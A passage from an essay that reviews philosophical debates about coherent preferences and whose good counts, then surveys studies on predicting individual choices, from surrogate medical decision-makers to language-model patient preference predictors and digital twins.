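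Mamou agrees with the idea but shows that the test is unreliable. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home, and Rome to mountaineering, but she chooses home over Rome because she gets homesick in Rome when she could have stayed at home. For her, Rome is the option that changes with the alternative. Her choices make as much sense as Maurice's, but she may well prefer mountaineering to staying at home in every case, so she fails the test. Another traveller, Alanis, is just like Mauricette except that she happens to pass the test, for a reason unrelated to why her choices form a circle.

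Dreier could test every imaginary comparison of this kind, but Mamou thinks it unreasonable to make people work through them all before we accept their descriptions. He argues that decision theory assumes a description that already includes everything relevant to the person. The theory doesn't determine whether a particular description does so.

This seems enough to defend the moderate Humean's position. Whether Maurice minds looking like a coward is a fact about Maurice, and we can require his preferences to be consistent with it without judging whether he *should* mind. But this makes it harder to work from a list of preferences, because we can't tell whether they are consistent until we know what the person cares about in each option, and the list may not include that.

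### Reasons that rest on nothing further

Consistency might matter to Maurice only because he wants to be consistent, in which case the principles would bind only people who want to follow them. Dreier argued in 1997 that the instrumental principle, at least, can't depend on a desire in this way. Suppose a man wants to keps his teeth and knows he must see a dentist to keep them, but is not moved to go. Giving him a further desire to do whatever satisfies his desires wouldn't help. Going to the dentist would be a means to satisfying that desire too, and he isn't moved to take the means to what he wants. Dreier concluded that nobody could have reasons for action without the instrumental principle.

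Even if the principle is indispensable, it might seem to need worthwhile ends to work on. Hubin presents the problem as three claims.

1. Practical reason recommends things only as means to a person's ends.
2. An end gives no support to the means unless there is a reason for the end.
3. A person's ultimate ends are neither rational nor irrational in themselves.

If all three are true, we never have a reason to do anything. Hubin rejects the second and explains why by comparing reasons with laws. A parking rule is valid because the council made it under powers that a statute gave it, and the statute is valid because parliament passed it in the proper way. If we keep tracing validity back, we eventually reach the basic rule by which officials recognize something as law. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen said that we presuppose this rule to be valid. H. L. A. Hart replied that it is neither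 valid nor invalid, because "valid" just means that a rule meets the tests set by the basic rule. He compared it to the metal bar in Paris that once defined the metre, which we can't sensibly call accurate or inaccurate.

In the same way, Hubin thinks, what a person values for its own sake is neither advisable nor inadvisable. It is a plain fact about her psychology, and an action is advisable for her if it serves what she values.

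This still leaves plenty of room for error. Hubin's character Amelia wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother and tries to get it by keeping the peace. But her mother will change only if Amelia stands up to her, so keeping the peace is inadvisable by Amelia's own standard. Amelia can even have a reason to stop caring about an ultimate end. If a healthy relationship is impossible and she can't stop working for it, she would achieve more of her other ends if she no longer wanted it.

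Hubin accepts that his view makes rational advice less impressive than many people want it to be. Someone who shares the basic values of the Nazi party has reasons, in this sense, to act on them, but Hubin would urge that person not to. The principle is universal because it applies to everyone who has ends, much as rules of grammar apply to whatever a speaker wants to say, but it doesn't recommend the ends.

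### Coherence as part of valuing

The philosopher Sharon Street offers an explanation of why the instrumental principle applies to everyone with values. As a constructivist, she thinks things are valuable only because their value follows from the standpoint of creatures who already value something. According to *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, she holds that part of judging that you must do something is judging that you have reason to take the necessary means. Someone who judges that she must get to Rome immediately therefore has a reason to take a plane, even if she hasn't realized that only a plane would be fast enough. If she knows this and still insists that she has no reason at all to take one, Street thinks she hasn't really judged that she must get to Rome.

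On this view, the principle doesn't need a value outside us to justify it, because anyone who didn't follow it at all wouldn't be valuing anything. Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, is a constructivist too, but thinks practical reasoning also commits everyone to moral duties. Street denies this and thinks the content of people's reasons depends on the values they happen to start with.

Critics therefore ask about an ideally coherent Caligula, a version of the Roman emperor who values torturing people for fun and has no conflicting values. Street's view implies that he has reason to torture people. She also discusses a woman who values a trim figure above everything, including her life, and who is fully consistent and has no false beliefs. Street suggests that after long talks to make sure of all this, we might tell the woman to "go for it". Street thinks such cases seem absurd mainly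 because we forget how strange these people would have to be. An actual person with anorexia almost certainly has other values that starving would defeat.

That is a good point about the woman, but it is less reassuring about Caligula, because other people suffer when he acts on his coherent values. Street can still say that his victims and the rest of us have every reason to stop him, but she can't say that he is making a mistake.

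In another case, from Derek Parfit, a man cares about pain in the usual way except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) notes a complication that Street herself points out. If the man starts to mind the pain when Tuesday arrives, his earlier selves will have arranged suffering that his Tuesday self wants to avoid. So it isn't clear that he is coherent over time, even if his preferences fit together at each moment.

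Schroeder (2007), in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, considers two standard complaints about basing reasons on desires. One is that it gives people too many reasons, such as a reason for Caligula to torture people. The other is that it gives them too few, since someone who doesn't care about a drowning child would have no reason to save the child. Schroeder argues that the strength of these complaints depends on whether a Humean has to make the weight of a reason proportional to the strength of the desire behind it. Without that assumption, Caligula's reason might weigh almost nothing, but the Humean then has to explain what makes it so light, if it isn't the weakness of his desire.

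### Soup, salad and standing in line

Incoherent people cause a different problem for Street. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes someone who judges that she ought to have soup for lunch rather than salad, and also that she ought to have salad rather than soup. She holds both views at once and knows she can't have both dishes, so she isn't just undecided. On Street's account, neither view counts as a real judgement, so neither gives her a reason. But both dishes are tasty, filling and cheap, so it is hard to believe she has no reason to eat either.

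Street thinks that when a person's judgements conflict, the one that is more deeply her own prevails. For example, someone with a nut allergy who wants both a long life and a bowl of chilli should refuse the chilli if it contains nuts. But this case is easy, because a desire for chilli is rarely deep.

We can't easily derive a reason for soup from her judgement that she ought to have some lunch, because soup is a sufficient means to having lunch but not a necessary one. If people had a reason to take *any* sufficient means to an end they ought to pursue, then someone who ought to relieve her hunger would have a reason to kill herself, since that would relieve it. A defender could say that this reason is so weak that mentioning it sounds absurd. But most people firmly judge that they have no reason at all to kill themselves, and on Street's own view it would be odd if such a weak reason overrode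 such a deep conviction.

The article concludes that constructivists can't solve the problem, but the problem seems smaller than that suggests. Having soup *or* salad is a necessary means to having lunch at this café, so on Street's account the woman still has a reason to have one or the other, and she can toss a coin to decide which. Street does have to give up the natural thought that the soup's being tasty is itself a reason to choose it, even for someone too confused to see it as one.

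Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, thinks that Street and Korsgaard both overlook part of what guides people. In his example, Igor joins the queue at a museum without weighing the benefits, because walking past everyone never occurs to him. He has absorbed a social norm, which shapes what he notices and considers as grammar shapes speech. The norm isn't part of reasoning as such, since people elsewhere may not queue, and it isn't quite something he values. Walden argues that such norms may also help to determine what a person has reason to do. A nurse may likewise never consider leaving a frightened patient to get to a meeting on time. If Walden is right, this could matter to what she should do, though it wouldn't appear among her wants or in her trait scores.

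### Is a rule of reason any less strange than a moral one?

People often reject attitude-independent value because they don't see how it could fit into a scientific picture of the world. Hampton (1998), in *The authority of reason*, argues that this objection also counts against the instrumental principle. If the nurse should take the means to her ends whatever they are, the authority of that "should" can't come from any particular desire of hers, so it must be objective. If objective authority is too strange to exist, there is no instrumental principle. Otherwise, we have lost a main reason for doubting that moral rules have such authority.

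One reply compares the instrumental principle with logic. Someone who believes that all the wards are full, and that this is a ward, should not also believe that it has an empty bed. Few people think we need moral facts to explain that. If the instrumental principle is no stranger than this requirement of logic, accepting it doesn't commit us to much. Hampton could answer that the authority of logic is objective too, and that she is defending this kind of objective authority.

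The reply still helps, because someone can deny that things have value independently of anyone's attitudes and still accept some rules that hold independently of anyone's attitudes. For example, she may doubt that friendship is good for a contented hermit because her only evidence for it is that most people like having friends. That gives her no reason to doubt that the hermit's plans should fit together. Hampton's argument does work against people who reject attitude-independent value because they think no rule could have authority over people regardless of what they want. They must give up either this reason for rejecting it or the view that the instrumental principle is a binding rule.

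Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues that the instrumental principle can't be the only requirement of practical reason. As Hubin reconstructs her argument, if a person's ends are whatever she pursues, she can't fail to pursue them, and the principle gives no guidance. So we have to distinguish her ends from what she pursues. We could say that her ends are what she has reason to want, but that already involves reasons for having ends. Or we could say that they are what she "really" wants, as opposed to what tempts her at the moment, but that seems to assume that she *ought* to pursue what she really wants, which isn't a rule about means.

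Hubin replies that "she ought to pursue what she really wants" states the Humean view rather than adding to it. He agrees that it isn't a rule about means, but denies that it needs anything more basic to support it, for the same reason that Hart's basic rule of law doesn't.

People who don't accept Hubin's comparison with law can give another reply. They can take the principle to require only that the nurse either sit the exam or stop aiming to be a manager. She can then violate it even if she never had a reason to become a manager, just as someone can contradict himself even if neither of his statements is true. This seems to answer Korsgaard's claim that without rules about ends there could be no requirement to take the means. But it also weakens the principle. The nurse could always satisfy it by giving up her aim, so it can't show that she has a reason to sit the exam.

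### Doubts about the instrumental principle itself

Both sides so far accept that people ought to take the means to their ends. Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, thinks there is no such requirement. He is a Humean and accepts that a rule of reason independent of desire would be a problem for his view. He holds that a genuine rule of this kind must be possible to break, and that what it demands must be evidently reasonable.

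Finlay starts with a simple rule: if you want something, you ought to do what brings it about. He then revises it as problems appear. Nobody is irrational for failing to do the impossible, or for missing a means she didn't know about. If several means would work, she needs only one. Suppose a man wants to give his wife a sapphire ring and could get one only by stealing it. Surely he isn't rationally required to steal, so the rule must allow him to give up the end instead. But it isn't always reasonable to require even that. If you value world peace and come to believe that the only way to get it is to slaughter half the world's population, you shouldn't have to stop valuing peace. The rule must therefore apply only to ends a person is committed to achieving, not to everything she wants or values.

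By this point, Finlay thinks, the rule fails the other test, because nobody can be committed to an end and knowingly fail to take any means to it. Suppose the nurse says she is determined to be a manager, knows that registration for the exam closes at midnight, and watches television until one. Finlay could say that by midnight she was no longer committed. But people often say after such evenings that they wanted the thing all along and let themselves down, and sometimes they are right. A person can stay committed to something for years and still fail, through fear or tiredness, to act when they need to. Finlay has to say that nobody in such a case was still committed, which seems less plausible than accepting that some of them were.

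Not much would change for the nurse if he were right. Her adviser could still say, "You can't be a manager without the exam." This would be a fact about hospitals, and if she wanted the post, it would probably be enough to get her to register.

In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan objects to the instrumental principle for another reason. Sylvan agrees that rational people's attitudes have to fit together, but denies that they fit together as means and ends. In ordinary speech, a means is something we use to bring about a result, as when someone campaigns for disarmament to promote peace. Much practical thinking doesn't involve means in this sense. If I respect your privacy, I knock before entering your room. Knocking is what respecting your privacy amounts to when I am at your door, not a technique for producing more privacy in the world. Similarly, someone may treasure a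 scarf because a friend gave it to her, even if she hardly ever wears it. She values the scarf because she values the friendship, but it isn't a means to the friendship.

Sylvan proposes that a person's actions are held together by what she does them *for the sake of*. When the nurse sits with a dying man, she may do it for his sake without aiming at any result. A file that listed "patients' comfort" as her goal and "sitting with patients" as her method would misdescribe her, and a reader might conclude from it that she would be just as happy managing a ward where somebody else did the sitting.

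This account of the privacy and scarf cases is convincing, but it may not replace the instrumental principle everywhere. The nurse's exam is a means, and she may care nothing about it for its own sake. Either way, on Sylvan's view people can still be incoherent by their own standards, which is what a believer in universal principles most needs.

### Six possibilities

There are more positions in this debate than accepting facts about what everyone should value or rejecting all norms. Wei Dai lays out six in *Six plausible meta-ethical alternatives*, ordered from the most normative facts to the fewest.

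| | Possibility | Dai's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are facts about what everyone should prefer, and most intelligent beings come to share similar preferences because advanced civilizations tend to discover them | Realist and internalist |
| 2 | There are facts about what everyone should value, and they move most intelligent beings, but other motives do too, so people share moral values and also have values of their own | Realist and externalist |
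| 3 | There are no such facts, but there are facts about how to turn things that aren't yet preferences into preferences | Relativist |
| 4 | There are no facts of either kind, but each person who reflects will settle on one set of values | Subjectivist |
| 5 | There are no facts of either kind, and where reflection leads may depend on whether you had a cup of coffee first | Moral anti-realist |
| 6 | There are no facts even about what is rational | Normative anti-realist |

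In possibilities 3, 4 and 5, there are universal facts about rationality but no facts about what everyone should value. Hubin's and Street's views belong somewhere among these three. Finlay's scepticism about the instrumental principle is closer to the sixth, though Dai illustrates the sixth with a different possibility, that no theory of rational decision does best in every situation and there is no agreed way to say which does best overall.

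The third possibility matters most for the question of what a person's preferences leave out. Dai counts emotions, drives, vague moral intuitions and circular preferences among the things that aren't yet preferences. Most people have many of these. Suppose a nurse prefers the clinic to the ward, the ward to management, and management to the clinic, and that no more detailed description of the jobs removes the circle. Transitivity requires her to change something, but reversing any one of the three preferences would satisfy it.

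| Preference she reverses | Her new order |
|---|---|
| Management over the clinic | Clinic, ward, management |
| The clinic over the ward | Ward, management, clinic |
| The ward over management | Management, clinic, ward |

Each repair puts a different post first, and all three are equally consistent. If the third possibility is true, one of them may be the right repair for her. If the fourth is true, the right one is whichever she would settle on after reflection. If the fifth is true, there may be no right repair.

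Dai finds the third possibility plausible because it would be strange if there were facts about what is rational but none about how to become rational. This might not be so strange, since there are facts about which arrangements of furniture leave enough space for a door to open, but there is no single correct way to rearrange a room where it can't. To establish the third possibility, we would need a rule for choosing between repairs, and the obvious rules are open to dispute. A person could give up whichever preference is weakest, for example, but a strong preference may come from habit or fear, and a weak one from something the person has only just begun to understand.

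A person can accept all the coherence principles and still have no way to get from her actual state of mind to a definite ranking. The principles apply to preferences, and knowing what is good for her is difficult partly because she doesn't have all the preferences yet.

### What is left of "good for someone"?

*Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a villain's health can be good for him without being a good thing. So someone can deny that anything makes the world better and still say that some things are good for people. But if nothing has value independently of anyone's attitudes, then the villain's health can be good for him only because of somebody's attitudes, and we have to ask whose.

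The case of the stranger on the train suggests that a person can get what she wants without being any better off, even when all her wants are coherent and well informed. If a nurse hopes that a former patient abroad will recover, her utility function includes that wish along with her wish for free evenings. The coherence principles apply to both wishes in the same way, so they don't distinguish the wants that concern her own good from those that don't.

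Barrett divides a person's wants by asking for whose sake the person wants each thing. This may well be a real difference in her psychology, but it is a further claim that one of these groups contains the wants we should satisfy if we care about her. People who believe in attitude-independent value can say that this claim is correct or incorrect, while people who don't must base it on their own attitudes.

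This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to help. Suppose the nurse's brother has some money to spend for her benefit. He thinks a good life is an enjoyable one, so he plans to send her on holiday. She would rather he gave the money to a children's hospice that she will never visit, and no amount of learning or reflection would change her mind. If he buys the holiday, he does what he thinks is good for her and not what she wants. If it were a fact that enjoyment is what benefits people, he could at least say he was right about her good, and they could argue about whether he should have overruled her. Without such a fact, the holiday reflects only his idea of what people should have.

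The same thing can happen with two people. If he could either give his sister and her daughter a small treat each or give the daughter one large treat, both might prefer the large treat. If he insists on two small treats because they would bring more enjoyment in total, he is the only one of the three who wants that result.

The brother could avoid this by always giving people what they would want overall if they were fully informed. But then he has to satisfy wishes that have little to do with people's own lives. Somebody might want the number of pebbles in a distant jar to be even. Worse, many people might each want a certain stranger to suffer, though none of them will ever learn whether he does. If their wishes are numerous and strong enough, the total will favour making him suffer. The brother will surely refuse to count cruel wishes, but then he is again using his own standard to decide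 which wishes matter.

He would also have to decide whose wishes to include. People who will never be born might have had wishes about a world without them, and a being with no feelings might still have aims. If he leaves these out because he can't sympathize with them, he is again applying his own standard.

Relying partly on his own standard seems the lesser problem. Everyone who helps has some idea of what a good life involves, and most people want much of what such ideas include, so a helper's idea and the other person's wishes seldom conflict as sharply as they do here. He can also give his sister's wishes a great deal of weight without treating them as a definition of her good. He can tell her that he would love her to have a holiday, then send the money to the hospice because she asked him to, and still think that the holiday would have been better for her.

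## How well can others predict what a particular person would choose?

An adviser judging which post would suit the nurse often has to guess how she would choose in situations she has never faced. Hospitals depend on such guesses every day, because many patients are too ill to say which treatment they want and never wrote their wishes down.

### Deciding for someone who can't be asked

When patients can't decide for themselves, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, most often a close relative. Under the *substituted judgment* standard, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. For example, a woman deciding about dialysis for her comatose father should consider what he would have chosen rather than what she wants for him.

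Because incapacitated patients can't say what they would choose, researchers test surrogates' predictions with patients who can still decide. They ask the patients what treatment they would want in an imaginary illness, and ask the surrogates to predict the answers. For example, they ask patients to imagine that a major stroke has left them in a coma, unable to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake, and to say whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, describe a review of 16 such studies, covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of surrogates and patients. Surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

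Surrogates chosen by the patient predicted the patient's choices no more accurately than next of kin appointed by law, and those who had discussed treatment with the patient did no better than those who hadn't. According to Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, giving surrogates the patient's prognosis and exercises for clarifying the patient's values didn't help either. Doctors were even less accurate than relatives.

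Relatives may predict poorly partly because they consult their own wishes. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, asked 90 pairs of relatives at a hospital in Saudi Arabia to rank 47 statements about the end of life by priority. Each person gave their own ranking and then predicted their relative's. On average, the predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with the predictor's own ranking, but only 0.42 with the relative's (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). Some of that 0.42 arose because relatives tend to think alike. After the researchers allowed for the predictor's own views, the correlation fell to 0.26, a rough measure of what people knew about their relative in particular.

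They were still confident, rating their ability to decide for the other person at 3.35 out of 4 on average. Spouses were the most confident, but siblings were better at predicting which outcomes the other would find acceptable (67%, against 55% for spouses). Most participants were fairly young and healthy, so many may never have had reason to discuss dying.

### What most people would want

If 75% of people would refuse a treatment, someone who predicts that everybody will refuse it is right 75% of the time without knowing any of them. Doing better than a coin toss is therefore too low a standard for judging relatives' predictions.

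Shalowitz and colleagues compared relatives with a simple rule that they drew from surveys of Americans. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and that otherwise they don't. In the scenarios where the rule gave an answer, it was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates were right in 78.4%. (Surrogates probably did better here than in the whole review because these scenarios were easier, with familiar conditions such as comas.)

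The rule ignores who the patient is, yet the patient's relatives did no better overall. They may still have made different mistakes. The rule is wrong about everyone who would want to be kept alive in a permanent coma, but a relative might know that the patient would want this. Similarly, some Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions in all circumstances, and their families would probably predict that correctly.

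Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this approach into a proposal for a *patient preference predictor*. It would use a large survey to measure how treatment preferences vary with characteristics such as age and sex, then use the preferences of similar people to predict what a patient would want. Suppose a 70-year-old Native American man with a doctorate and severe Alzheimer's disease develops pneumonia. If 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in that condition, the predictor would indicate that he probably would refuse them too. This resembles Railton's suggestion that we can learn about a person's good from people like them.

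The public seems to like the idea of patient preference predictors. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,169 people, 78.9% of whom would want such a predictor to play a part if a car accident left them unable to decide. Some philosophers object that respecting a patient takes more than predicting their choice from data about other people, however accurately. On a strong version of this view, a decision made for a patient should rest only on reasons the patient would have considered, which probably don't include "most men like me refuse".

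### A model of one patient

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a tool for predicting what an individual patient would choose. It uses the case of S, a married woman of 26 who is in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A predictor based on group data might predict that most young women like her would not want it to continue, but a personalized predictor could predict that S would.

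Their proposal uses a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it. Developers would *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a smaller collection of text, in this case text by or about the patient. It could include:

- emails, blog posts and social media posts, along with records of past treatment decisions
- answers the patient gave, while still able to decide, to questions about imaginary illnesses
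- the patient's choices in experiments that make people trade one thing off against another
- what relatives and friends say about the patient's wishes.

Developers could give medical records more influence than shopping history, for example by training on them more times. They could also start from a model already trained on surveys of the whole population. The finished predictor would estimate which treatment S wants, how she wants the decision made (including how much say her family should have), and how strong and certain those preferences are.

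Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues were working on a prototype, but nobody had tested this design by April 2026, according to their paper *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). The closest system, which Starke, Jox and colleagues built in 2025 with other machine-learning methods, was up to 70.6% accurate. They describe this as at least as good as typical estimates for human surrogates. But surrogates scored 68% on one set of scenarios and 78% on another, so we would need to test both on the same questions before concluding that the system matches relatives.

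Critics raised many objections between 2024 and 2026. Starke and Jox worried that a personalised language model might reproduce the views most common in its original training text, even if the patient disagreed with them. Earp and colleagues replied that developers can adjust how strongly the patient's own text influences the model, and that only experiments will show how well this works.

Other critics distrust the data because people often use social media to present their lives as they want others to see them. Earp and colleagues reply that people also present a polished version of themselves when they plan their care in advance, and that the predictor could use other sources. This is fair, but it suggests that social media and advance care plans are both less reliable as evidence.

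The wording of a question can also change a language model's answer, just as it changed people's answers in the experiments on saving lives. But a percentage on a screen usually seems more settled than a hesitant relative's answer, and some critics fear that families would find it hard to resist. Earp and colleagues would make the predictor optional and leave families and doctors responsible for the decision.

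Some critics think a program can't respect patients unless it understands their reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether your grandfather wants treatment even if you don't know why. They add that the program could show the family evidence, such as an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, like a friend's father after a stroke. This seems the most promising part of the proposal, because the family could read the email and judge for themselves how much it matters.

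One critic would rather spend the money on getting people to write their wishes down. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of effort to do this have had limited success, and they cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead makes care more likely to match patients' goals.

### Do models of individuals beat the average person?

Outside medicine, researchers have already tested many *digital twins*, language models designed to answer as one particular person would. Most of the tests use two kinds of score, and a twin can do well on one and badly on the other.

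Accuracy usually measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 5 when the person answers 6 scores 0.83. Correlation measures whether people who give higher answers have twins that also give higher answers. Suppose three people answer 4, 5 and 6, and all three twins answer 5. The twins' average accuracy is 0.89, but we can't learn from their answers how the three people differ.

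*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Peng and colleagues that shows how much this matters. The study used "twins", which were models of Americans who had each answered more than 500 survey questions. It compared the twins' answers with the people's own on 164 new measures, and varied the information the model was given about each person.

| What the model knew | Average accuracy |
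|---|---|
| The person's full survey record | 0.748 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age | 0.746 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 |

The full record made the model only about one percentage point more accurate than it was with no information about the person. The average correlation was 0.20, and the twins varied less than the real people did on 154 of the 164 measures.

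Park and colleagues had more success in 2026 with two-hour interviews of 1,052 Americans. They divided each twin's accuracy by how consistently the person repeated their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the twin predicts 66% of all the answers correctly, the twin scores about 0.83. On a general survey of attitudes, twins that had the interviews averaged about 0.83, and twins that had only demographic facts averaged 0.74. In economic games, where people make decisions as well as giving opinions, the twins scored 0.66.

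Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a long-running German survey about work, family and daily life, and tested them on 183 questions whose answers the models hadn't been given. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation was 0.59, much higher than in Peng's study. Both scores rose as the models received more of a person's answers, but by less each time. Accuracy was also higher when the models received all of a person's original answers rather than a written summary of the person. The higher correlation may be partly due to the questions, since someone's answers about their job and income help predict their other answers on the same subjects.

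Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested digital twins built on several models on 17 judgement and choice tasks. Accuracy was between 68% and 72%, but most correlations were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks the correlations were no better than chance. In a separate test using a personality questionnaire, the twins did much better when given a person's full record, or the parts of it most relevant to personality, than when given only demographic facts.

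The twins also chose more sensibly than people do. In one vaccination scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but with five of the models, fewer than 10% of twins did. Several models showed no framing effect. When a model gives nearly everyone's twin the same sensible answer, that answer is little evidence of what any one person would choose after careful thought. This is a reason not to treat such a twin as the person with their errors removed, which is what economists who purify preferences want.

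The nurse's file contains her trait scores, and *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested models on scores like these. The study gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked the models to fill in a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as each person would. It compared the results with random draws from the general population's scores and with the same models' answers without the posts.

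The posts didn't consistently help. On openness to experience, GPT-4 was off by an average of 0.50 points on a five-point scale, while two smaller models that hadn't read the posts were off by 0.47. GPT-4 was off by about 0.2 points for the most open quarter of people and about 1.1 for the least open quarter, as we would expect if it tended to describe everyone as open.

Di Cursi and colleagues then gave the models each person's actual Big Five scores instead of the posts. GPT-4 turned these into fairly faithful answers about extraversion and neuroticism, but the smaller models mostly didn't. All four models were old by late 2026, so newer ones may do better. But even a perfect result would only recover the individual answers that the scores summarise. It wouldn't show that a model could predict a person's choices, such as whether an introverted nurse would accept a promotion.

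These studies give some support to Starke and Jox's worry about models that fall back on common views. A model can be right about most people most of the time by giving typical answers, and it needs a lot of relevant information to do much better. These models are most likely to be wrong about people with unusual preferences, who have the most to gain from a personalised predictor.

### What people say they like in an answer

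A predictor can learn from what people say they want or from what they choose. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the two using PRISM, a public collection of people's conversations with AI systems from late 2023. In their sample, 1,396 people first rated how much they cared about seven qualities in an AI's answers, such as being factual, creative or safe. Each person then had up to seven conversations, and up to four systems answered each opening message. The person rated each of these answers from 1 to 100, which gave 29,347 rated answers.

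Length, which the survey hadn't asked about, was the feature most strongly linked to high ratings. Among answers to the same message, an answer that was one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings also went with higher ratings, and refusals with lower ones.

Whether people's stated priorities matched their ratings depended on how the researchers measured the qualities. They first used simple text features, such as how many numbers and names an answer contained as a sign of how informative it was. On average, people who said they cared more about a quality didn't clearly reward the matching feature. But they did give higher ratings to systems that other participants had found strong on that quality. So people's stated priorities were related to their ratings, but revealed little about which features of an answer would please them.

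More concrete remarks were more informative. People who wrote that they wanted shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even in later conversations. This suggests that asking the nurse how many hours of meetings she could stand in a week may reveal more than asking how much she values "leadership".

Chen and colleagues also tried to predict which of two answers a person would rate higher. A model of what people in general like predicted correctly for 65.8% of pairs. They then added different kinds of information about the person.

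| What they added | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stated priorities, used in four ways | −0.23 to +0.02 |
| Demographic facts and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| How the person weighted each feature in other conversations | −0.02 |
| The person's written comments on other conversations | +0.13 |
| (A better model of people in general, with nothing personal) | +1.11 |

The best personal information added about one correct prediction per 770 pairs. Chen and colleagues did find stable differences between people, especially in how much they liked long answers, so this small gain doesn't mean that people all want the same thing. But with a median of six conversations per person, they couldn't measure any one person's tastes reliably. Estimates from one half of each person's conversations had almost no correlation with estimates from the other half. More conversations per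 person might help, though an earlier study of 530 PRISM participants also found that training a model on one person's preferences was only marginally better than training it on everyone's.

### Describing your preferences or showing them

Someone who asks an AI system to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get one with a dreadful layover because they didn't think to rule that out. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, use this example to introduce an experiment on whether people convey their preferences better through instructions or choices.

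Ellis and Huang had 267 Americans choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions telling an AI system, Claude Opus 4.5, how to choose for them. Participants could look back at their choices as they wrote, and had a reason to write carefully because Claude's decisions could determine their bonus. The participants then chose from 13 new pairs. Ellis and Huang counted how often Claude correctly predicted these new choices when given different information.

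| What the system received | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Two earlier choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to reveal inconsistencies like the one in Allais's problem. Easy pairs helped less, presumably because nearly everyone answers them the same way. A standard economic model that estimated each person's attitude to risk from the same 13 choices did about as well as the AI system, at 75%.

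Descriptions written by an AI did about as well as the choices themselves, so words can evidently carry most of the information. People found it hard to write such descriptions. Their instructions often used words like "highest" and "chance", while the AI wrote more about expected value. People who showed more of the inconsistent patterns were harder to predict from either source, especially from their instructions. Someone who simply weighs prizes by their chances has less to explain than someone who also gives special weight to certainty.

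Choices had an advantage of only three points on average. They worked better for 46% of people, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Participants also had to pick which of the two the system should use. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that worked better for them, which was not clearly better than guessing. So we can't simply let people decide how an adviser should get to know them.

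Past choices improved predictions by nine points in this experiment but not at all in the PRISM analysis, probably because lotteries differ in only a few ways. Thirteen choices are therefore enough to learn a lot about how someone trades the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. Chatbot answers differ in many more ways, and each rating reflects many of those differences at once. Jobs are more like chatbot answers, and most people have chosen between jobs only a few times. The nurse's adviser will therefore have to ask her about particular features of the work as well as look at her past choices.

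### Predicting a choice and doing someone good

Even a perfect predictor would not satisfy every surrogate. Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 surrogates, and 21 supported using predictors if these made surrogates more accurate. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they based decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen. They could still treat a prediction as evidence, since a person's preferences are often a sign of what would benefit them, but it wouldn't settle what was best for the patient.

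A critic, Schwan, asked whether a personalised predictor should aim at the choice a patient would make or the choice that best fits the patient's values. The two can differ, as when a patient needs a drip but would have refused it because of a morbid fear of needles. Earp and colleagues chose values, so their predictor should favour the drip.

Predicting what fits a patient's values seems the right aim, but it makes the predictor harder to test. If researchers score it against what patients say they would choose, recommending a drip to a patient who says they would refuse it counts as an error, while predicting the refusal would count as correct. To score it on values, researchers would need another way to find out what the patient valued and to decide which fears to set aside. Economists face the same difficulty when they try to separate a person's true preferences from their mistakes.

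Advice might do people more good when the adviser knows more about them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested some effects of giving a chatbot personal information. They had 992 people spend 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days talking to a chatbot about their relationships. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another's had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's had a profile of each person based on a long questionnaire about their life and personality.

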